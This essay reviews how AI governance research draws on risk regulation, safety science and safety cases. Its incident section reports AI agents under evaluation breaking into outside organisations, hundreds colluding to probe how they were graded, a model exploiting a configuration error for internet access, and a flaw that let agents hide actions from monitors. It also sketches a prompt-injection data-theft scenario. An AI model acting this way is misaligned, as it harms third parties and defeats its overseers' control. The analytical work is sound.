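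Copyright shows why Easterbrook and Lessig each had a point. Easterbrook hoped that every file would carry its own copying terms, which computers would read and enforce automatically. Two years later Congress passed a law against breaking such digital locks. Lessig pointed out that it punished people for making tools to break a lock even when the copying itself would have been legal. Recognizing this problem required knowing both what rights copyright law gave readers and how software could take them away. Lessig also used old law where it fitted, suggesting that trespass law might help against junk email.

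In *Structuring Techlaw* (2021), Crootof and Ard criticize legal scholars for usually asking whether a technology is exceptional, because this leads each new group of specialists to reinvent earlier answers. They propose asking instead what kind of uncertainty the technology creates, and they distinguish three kinds, using the example of a speed limit and a self-driving car.

- **Application.** Does a limit written for human drivers apply to the car at all?
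- **Purpose.** If the limit exists because people react slowly, it may be pointless for a computer. If it exists to save fuel, it still makes sense.
- **Institutions.** Should a court, a legislature or a road safety agency decide?

The self-driving car is new, but lawyers have asked these three questions about many earlier machines. Crootof and Ard think that existing law usually covers a new technology well enough. They accept that lawmakers should sometimes rebuild a whole system of regulation, and AI may be such a case, but under their method anyone who says so must show which rule fails and why. They cite a similar complaint from 2020 by Hin-Yan Liu, Matthijs Maas and others, who thought that lawyers studied technologies one at a time and too much in isolation. At least one early AI governance researcher was already arguing against this habit.

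In 2026 Crootof and Ard published a free coursebook that covers the legal questions raised by all technologies, according to the University of Richmond's *Technology and the law* (2026). Such a general course is closer to what Easterbrook wanted than a course on AI law would be.

### Is AI a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known recent case against treating AI as exceptional in a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI a "normal" technology, meaning that people can intervene at every step between a new method and its effects on society. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word doesn't belittle AI.

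"AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Its evidence includes a program that American hospitals used to detect sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The program did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect an infection. Failures like this make hospitals and regulators cautious. Factories also took decades to benefit from electric motors, because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work.

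Critics have attacked the thesis on several grounds. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far harder to understand than electricity or the internet. On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* cites an interview in which Narayanan imagines company bosses handing most of their big decisions to AI advisers, and asks what would be normal about that. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, admires the label but says the argument does not apply to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

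Narayanan and Kapoor have trouble agreeing with the blogger Scott Alexander on what they disagree about. Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, thinks the main disagreement is about whether AI will soon improve itself. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor answered that self-improvement would not produce superintelligence, because better design cannot remove obstacles outside the system, such as slow institutions.

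At least part of the dispute can be tested. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported, in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving may not have been against the donors' interests, so this does not quite refute the prediction about persuasion, but it makes that prediction look much less likely to hold.

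One critic of the essay also repeated an earlier argument without knowing it. In 2026 a blogger published a long reply arguing that governance and technical safety work are urgent (oliviahelens, *AI is Not Normal Technology*). When a reader of the LessWrong copy, *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, said that it repeated Alexander's article, published a year earlier, the blogger agreed that the two overlapped a great deal and explained that the older piece had turned up only after publication.

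Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, they do not fully answer the early researchers. Dafoe and Bostrom were mostly asking about what comes after the world Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Narayanan and Kapoor say they do not know what that will be, and they compare planning for it now to trying to predict computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. They also argue that superintelligence, as people usually describe it, makes no sense, but a reader who is unsure of that still has reason to want some theory for it.

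### Four traits and four disciplines

AI Frontiers' 2025 commentary takes a middle position. It lists four traits of AI risk that no other field combines, and pairs each with a discipline that already deals with it. The last column gives my own judgement.

| Trait | Paired discipline | What the discipline offers | Is the trait new on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks change fast | Finance | A named person for each type of risk, and regular meetings to compare threats | No, although traders usually know what their products can do |
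| Someone is trying to cause harm | Cybersecurity | Separate analysis of the attacker and the defences | No for human attackers; largely yes when the product is the attacker |
| The risks are very broad | Enterprise risk management | Two sets of auditors, one inside the company and one outside | No; electricity is at least as broad |
| Society bears the harm | Environmental risk | Methods for weighing different harms and different kinds of evidence | No |

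Only the second trait contains something new by itself. AI Frontiers groups criminals who misuse a model with AI agents that do something their developers did not want. Engineers have long planned for misuse. As a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute points out, American car makers must allow for "ordinary abuse" of their cars, even if their contracts forbid it. The agents are the new part, because a car does not try to get around its own brakes.

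Advanced AI's combination of traits matters more than any single trait, because the remedy for one can depend on the absence of another. An environmental impact statement in the United States takes about four and a half years on average, and a developer would have replaced a model several times by then. A computer security team can let some attacks succeed and repair the damage, but that is unacceptable if one success could kill thousands of people. An enterprise risk manager protects the company, which may profit from a risk that falls on everyone else. A regulator who copied all these disciplines would have to change each one to work with the others.

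Some older hazards combine nearly as many traits as advanced AI. A new infectious disease spreads quickly and harms society at large, and a terrorist could release one. AI Frontiers also goes too far when it dismisses nuclear power as a model because reactors change slowly. Although reactor engineers know little about rapid change, they know a lot about safeguards that fail together.

### When the agents got out

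An incident in July 2026 tested these arguments. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking ability of its AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Between 11 and 13 July, some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

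METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) examined an evaluation involving about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation was scored. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up wrongly, some as early as April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reported that malicious software from one of the models had run on 15 systems.

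Older disciplines foresaw much of this. Biologists know that a dangerous pathogen can escape while people are studying it. In 1978 a photographer who worked above a smallpox laboratory in Birmingham, England, caught the disease and died. Teachers and managers know that people who face a test will study how the examiner marks it. Amodei and colleagues predicted something similar for machines in 2016, using the example of an office cleaning robot that disables its own vision so that it won't find any messes.

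Nuclear engineers would have doubted that the 1,200 separate agents were independent. If each of two backup pumps fails 1 time in 100, and the failures are independent, both will fail together 1 time in 10,000. If a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that also disables the other, both will fail about 1 time in 1,000. A shared cause of this kind arose in 1975 at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, when a worker checking for air leaks with a candle set fire to cables that served several safety systems. If 1,200 isolated agents each had an independent 1 per cent chance of attacking an outside company, about 12 would do so. When 700 do, their choices are not independent, and a tester who counts them as 1,200 separate trials will badly underestimate the worst case.

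Existing disciplines were less ready for hazards that cooperate, as AI agents can. Perrow's accidents come from parts that interact in unexpected ways, but those parts don't exchange messages about what to do next. Security specialists worry about people who conspire against their employer, and banks and nuclear forces often require two people to approve a dangerous act. This works because two people seldom want the same thing and both fear prison. Agents built on the same model may well want the same thing, and the threat of prison doesn't deter them. Few security teams would have planned for the agents' apparent motive, which was to find out how they were being graded, because they usually expect thieves, spies or vandals.

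The events raise problems for both sides of the debate. Narayanan and Kapoor say that risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, but systems still under evaluation attacked Hugging Face. The pair could reply that giving an agent access to a network is a kind of deployment. They also say that controlling AI "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Anthropic's badly configured tests partly support them, because careful engineers know how to fix a configuration. But Uber's managers also knew how to put a second person in the car and didn't, and safety scientists have spent decades explaining why organisations fail to do easy things.

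Early theorists of advanced AI were right to warn that systems might act against their controllers' wishes and to treat this as more than an ordinary malfunction. Their most famous scenario, in which Bostrom's treacherous machine bides its time and hides its aims from everyone, looks less accurate. These agents were trying to make sense of a scoring system, and they left tens of thousands of messages behind. The attack also gave the field part of the accident record it had lacked.

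Crootof and Ard's three questions work well here. The main American computer crime law punishes people who intentionally break into a computer. It is unclear how that applies to a company whose AI agents broke in during a test, when no employee had chosen the target. Lawmakers must then decide whether to punish carelessness as well, and whether courts, Congress or an agency should set the standard. Prosecutors have long had to ask what a company meant to do when no single employee meant to do it, but in this case a person may not have made the decision to attack.

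### New theory and old books

Advanced AI did need new theory, but only for a limited part of the subject. Nobody had a good account of a product that learns, plans, recognises tests and cooperates with copies of itself, so researchers had to write one. Whether that need excused them from reading the older theory is a separate question.

The novelty of advanced AI did not justify ignoring the older literatures. Someone who says that a method's assumptions fail for AI has to know what those assumptions are. Bostrom could make that claim in 2002 because he had read and cited work on risk analysis and precaution. A researcher who has not read such work may be right that AI is different, but only by luck. Some researchers today say they lack the time to read it, which is a separate excuse.

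The novelty argument also applies to only some of the older literatures. Its premises are about hazards, so they could limit the use of safety science and parts of risk regulation. But companies raced one another, lobbied officials and broke promises long before AI, and rich countries bargained with poor ones. Loury's model of patent races, for example, does not depend on accident records or on machines that obey. Armstrong and colleagues could have added a disaster that harms every competitor to Loury's model instead of starting without it.

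Reading older work can also show which part of a problem is new. A designer who knows why banks require two signatures can see in advance that two copies of one model are a weak substitute for two people, and may ask a different model or a person to give the second approval.

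## How far has the field reconnected with these disciplines since 2021?

Since 2021, AI governance researchers have borrowed a great deal from corporate risk management and safety engineering, less from regulatory studies, and very little from the political economy of technology or development studies. A few people at the Centre for the Governance of AI, the successor to Dafoe's group at Oxford, did much of the early borrowing, and AI companies and governments later adopted some of the results.

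### Three lines of defence

Banks often divide responsibility for risk among three groups of staff, an arrangement auditors call the three lines of defence. The people who make and sell a product must manage its risks. Specialists, such as risk managers and compliance lawyers, advise them and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors check the work of both groups and report directly to the board.

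*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapted this risk management model for AI companies. Financial regulators had promoted it after the 2007–2008 crisis, and in a 2015 survey three-quarters of the internal auditors who knew the model said their organisations followed it. Schuett found no sign that the big technology companies or laboratories such as OpenAI and DeepMind used it. Risk teams at technology companies mostly watched for lawsuits and bad publicity, and Schuett's main change was to have them cover harm to the public as well.

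Schuett also reported the older field's concerns that risk specialists may be too close to the people seeking profits, or lack the skill to challenge them, and critics' complaint that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". He found no good studies of whether the model reduces risk, but recommended it mainly because independent auditors might discover safeguards that look good on paper but fail in practice. His recommendation is sensible, though the model is a popular practice whose value nobody has shown.

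### Hazards and thresholds

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed ten techniques from industries such as finance, aviation and nuclear power. One is the bow-tie diagram, in which an analyst puts the accident in the middle, its possible causes on the left and its consequences on the right, then marks the barrier on each path. They thought the ten techniques would "certainly not be sufficient" for catastrophic risks from AI, but saw no excuse for companies that had not looked at them.

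One of the ten is Leveson's own method, system-theoretic process analysis, in which an analyst asks how each action meant to keep a system safe could go wrong. For example, if a monitoring program can pause an AI agent, the analyst asks how that pause could go wrong.

- The program may not pause the agent when it should.
- It may pause the agent so often for no reason that staff switch it off.
- It may act too late, after the agent has already sent data out.
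- Someone may lift the pause before anyone knows what happened.

In 2025 Simon Mylius applied the method to a monitored AI agent described by researchers connected with Britain's AI Security Institute. He found causes of failure that a less structured analysis could miss. This was a desk exercise, so it is better evidence that the method suits AI agents than that it would prevent accidents. Safety engineers had already begun analysing frontier models by 2022, when Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in safety-critical software, led a hazard analysis of Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, with co-authors from OpenAI including Miles Brundage.

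Regulators in other industries often state how much risk is too much. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has said since 2001 that the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people at an industrial site should not exceed 1 in 5,000 per year. In "Risk thresholds for frontier AI" (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Markus Anderljung advised AI companies to set similar limits, but not to rely on them directly, because nobody can yet estimate the probabilities well. They recommended that companies use the limits to decide which capabilities are too dangerous without safeguards, then test models for those capabilities. "A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks" (2024), a scheme for marking companies' safety policies, draws on this paper and on work on reactor safety.

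An existing limit is hard to extend to disasters as large as those AI researchers fear. For an AI disaster that kills 50,000 people, a thousand times the British figure, the limit would be 1 in 5 million a year if a disaster with ten times the deaths must be ten times less likely. If it must be a hundred times less likely, which was the Dutch rule for chemical plants, the limit would be 1 in 5 billion a year. No test of an AI model could confirm either figure, and the choice between them is political.

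Simeon Campos, who had criticized the scaling policies, proposed a replacement through SaferAI. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) follows the usual steps of risk management in other industries and adds rules that give each risk an owner and have the board oversee senior managers' decisions. In one important change for AI, a company would do most of the analysis before it finishes training a model, and agree in advance which safeguards each warning sign should trigger. This order seems right because there is strong pressure to release a model once training ends.

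*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares companies' frameworks with established risk management, and reports that twelve companies had published some kind of framework by December 2025. Researchers have also begun to use the older vocabulary. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) takes its terms from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and examines what frontier AI makes harder at each stage of risk management. By using ISO terms, and explaining why it says "mitigation" where an ISO document would say "reduction", it avoids the relabelling that AI Frontiers complained about.

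### Where safety cases came from

The most influential borrowed idea is the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), British nuclear regulation formally introduced it in 1965.

The oil industry adopted the safety case after the Piper Alpha disaster. In July 1988, workers on the North Sea platform started a pump without knowing that someone had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, killing 167 people. Inspectors had previously checked platforms against detailed rules, but Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, wanted operators to show how they would control such hazards. Under 1992 regulations, an operator needs an accepted safety case to run a platform.

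Britain extended the idea to railways in 1994, when it was privatising them. At first Railtrack, the company that owned the track, judged the train operators' safety cases. After a crash near Paddington station killed 31 people in 1999, the safety regulator took over that job. The regulator's power to refuse a case distinguishes these schemes from anything AI companies faced in 2024.

A safety case has three basic parts: a claim about what is safe, where and for how long; evidence, consisting of test results, calculations and records; and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The argument should also list its assumptions. Engineers usually draw these parts as a branching diagram with the main claim at the top.

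Suppose a company wants an AI assistant to read and answer its customers' emails for three months. The main hazard is that an attacker will hide an instruction in an email telling the assistant to send out other customers' data. The company expects 1,300 such attacks.

| Part | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chance of a theft during the trial is below 5 per cent. |
| Evidence on the assistant | It obeyed none of 3,000 hidden instructions in tests, so it probably obeys fewer than 1 in 1,000. |
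| Evidence on the filter | A filter on outgoing messages stopped 980 of 1,000 test leaks, so it misses about 1 in 50. |
| Argument | A theft needs both to fail, which happens in at most 1 attack in 50,000. Over 1,300 attacks, the chance of a theft is at most about 2.6 per cent. |
| Assumptions | Real attacks resemble the tests. The filter works equally well on attacks that have fooled the assistant. |

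The last assumption is the weak one, because an attacker who can fool the assistant can also tell it to disguise the data. If the filter then catches only half the leaks, the chance of at least one theft could be as high as 48 per cent, far above the company's limit. Safety engineers try to eliminate a hazard before they try to control it, so the company would do better to ask why the assistant needs access to other customers' data at all.

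### Safety cases for frontier AI

In March 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed safety cases for advanced AI and sorted the possible arguments into four types. A developer might argue that its model is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy although it could do harm, or that a credible AI adviser has judged it safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl et al., 2024) suggested uses for safety cases in both self-regulation and law. The AI Security Institute made safety cases a research agenda in the same year, and its researchers began to write templates, including one for arguing that a model is too weak to help much with cyberattacks.

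The easiest safety argument to make is that a model is not capable of causing a catastrophe, but it will be the first to fail as models improve. In 2024 Anthropic sketched parts of safety cases for when a developer cannot rule out that its model could cause a catastrophe and could hide its abilities during tests. The developer would then have to base its argument on controls or on what it knows about the model's internal workings.

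Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan work at the University of York, which has long been a leading place for research on safety cases. They reviewed the literature on AI safety cases and found that every paper in their survey drew on safety-critical industries in some way, but they object to how the papers used the older work. An industrial safety case starts at the design stage and continues until the system is scrapped, while most of the AI papers deal with the decision to release a finished model. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of choices its engineers made throughout development, and that bird-strike tests only add to that. They also found a template that went straight from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument connecting the two.

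These criticisms of the papers are fair, though developers have a partial excuse. Engineers can calculate how a thicker engine blade will behave, but developers can seldom predict how a change in training will affect a model, so they have to get more of their evidence from tests.

The York group observes that if a model had even a tiny chance of ending humanity, an ordinary risk assessment would treat the harm as infinite. To solve this, they turn to the British rule that operators must make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets an operator stop adding safety measures when further ones would cost grossly more than they are worth. But if the harm is infinite, no cost is too high, so the rule would never let a developer stop. The rule works only if someone first puts a limit on the harm, which is also Weitzman's problem.

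### Leveson's objection

Leveson, whose methods AI researchers have been borrowing, is skeptical of safety cases. She argued in 2011 that they invite confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. She would rather have analysts look for ways a system could be unsafe, and she found little evidence that safety cases work better than other methods.

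Her best example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board, about a year after its makers finished its safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the review, concluded that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork. He proposed renaming such documents "risk cases".

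Clymer and colleagues used "risk case" to mean an argument that a system is dangerous, and suggested that a developer's safety case should face one. The *International AI Safety Report* repeated the suggestion. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases and that the Ministry of Defence had rejected them. They are right about the history, but it is a weak argument against having someone attack a safety case. Doing so answers Leveson's objection more directly than anything the York group propose.

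Defenders of safety cases reply that every method of assessment suffers from confirmation bias, and that a written argument at least shows critics where to attack. In the email example, a reviewer could find the weak assumption because the company had written it down. But this only helps if a reviewer examines the argument, and an independent adviser approved the Nimrod's safety case without examining it properly. Ryan Greenblatt, who works on technical AI safety, makes a complaint similar to Leveson's and would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence.

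### OpenAI's new rule

OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September 2026, after one of them used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. On 28 September, the company wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that "structured safety documentation should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". (Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward.) Ideally, OpenAI added, the documents would amount to full safety cases, which it called an "aspirational north star".

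The guidelines address Leveson's objection, whether or not their writers had read her. Bu (卜) reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone must look for weaknesses in the safety case, estimate the risk independently and write a dissent, which the training team must answer. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then read the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, training pauses automatically, which addresses the first failure listed for the monitoring program.

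An assigned critic may have little influence, but in this scheme the critic needs to persuade only one reviewer to stop the run. However, all the reviewers are senior managers at a company that earns money from its models. Auditors must also be able to check the safety case, so the scheme now looks much like Schuett's three lines of defense.

OpenAI's first guidelines covered reinforcement learning but not the use of models inside or outside the company (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*), which is the opposite of the gap the York group found. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release. This is much closer to industrial practice.

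It is harder to say how rigorous the new cases are. OpenAI resumed frontier training on 1 October, three days after publishing the guidelines, although the work behind them had probably begun earlier. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that later that month METR and Redwood Research disclosed a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The two groups had found it in a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had repaired the flaws that affected its live safeguards, but the groups had not verified the repairs. Any safety case that relied on that monitoring would have been wrong, and its readers could not have known.

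### Official documents

The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, has a chapter on risk management that lists many of the older tools, including bow-tie diagrams, risk matrices, layered safeguards and safety cases. It took its definition of a safety case from Clymer and Buhl, according to Feakins and colleagues, so governments received the idea secondhand. The second report, published in February 2026, gives more space to companies' practices. It found that most of their risk management is still voluntary and that evidence of its effect in real use is limited.

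The European Union went further with its AI Act, which places legal duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. Companies that follow its safety and security chapter must search for risks beyond a fixed list, decide in advance which levels of risk they will accept, leave a margin for error, and send regulators a report that justifies releasing the model. The report resembles a safety case but is more modest. The chapter also separates the people who own a risk from those who monitor it and those who provide independent assurance, which is the three lines of defence model under other names.

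The chapter is management-based regulation, so officials must judge whether a company's plan is any good. Its effect on companies already shows in their documents. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices fit the European code and California's law. In it, OpenAI says that emerging standards inform its approach, including ISO 42001, a standard for managing AI.

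### Cited, or in the room?

Authorship is a better test of reconnection than citations. AI governance researchers who had read the older work did most of the early borrowing, with few specialists from the older fields as co-authors. Khlaaf's study of Codex was an exception. The York group took part mainly as critics, two years after the first papers on AI safety cases. By then, those papers had shaped the international report and companies' policies.

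Some specialists from these disciplines have since joined AI governance work. Contributors to the 2025 report include John McDermid, a safety engineer at York, and Daron Acemoglu, whose theory of directed technical change is relevant to steering research. Coglianese himself applied management-based regulation to AI in a 2025 article with Colton Crum. But such specialists are a small minority in official work, and most contributors to the report came from AI research and policy. Anderljung, for example, who was a vice-chair of the group that drafted the European code's rules on company governance, came from the Centre for the Governance of AI.

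Inside companies, the people who write and check safety cases come mainly from AI safety. Jasmine Wang, a co-lead of OpenAI's safety case programme, had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, also at OpenAI, had worked on early safety case papers. OpenAI dismissed all three around the beginning of October 2026. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they say that they had followed the company's working norms and that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Their account is disputed, but if they are right about the fear, it is a problem for a company that relies on written dissent.

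The outside reviewers also specialise in AI. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, for assessments "complementing our safety cases". Apollo will test four claims, including that training did not reward models for undermining their developers and that monitors could detect any reasoning about doing so. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but thinks their access falls short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. The groups probably know less than a nuclear inspector does about how organisations deceive themselves, though they know far more about language models.

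Safety science's work on organisation and culture remains underused. Feakins and colleagues object to a 2025 paper that seemed to treat arguments about organisation and culture as relevant only to weaker models. They think stronger models need safe organisations more. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports a related plea from David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team. When he resigned, Robinson wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI laboratories should run like nuclear plants. Perrow would have found that model less reassuring, since he wanted to abandon nuclear plants.

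The field still makes least use of development studies and the political economy of technology. Three lines of defence, risk thresholds and safety cases help a company keep risk below an acceptable level, but they don't determine who decides what level is acceptable. British ministers and regulators, who answer to Parliament, decided this for oil platforms. Companies mostly decide it themselves for frontier models, within limits that California and the European Union have begun to set, and most of the people who bear the risk live outside those jurisdictions.
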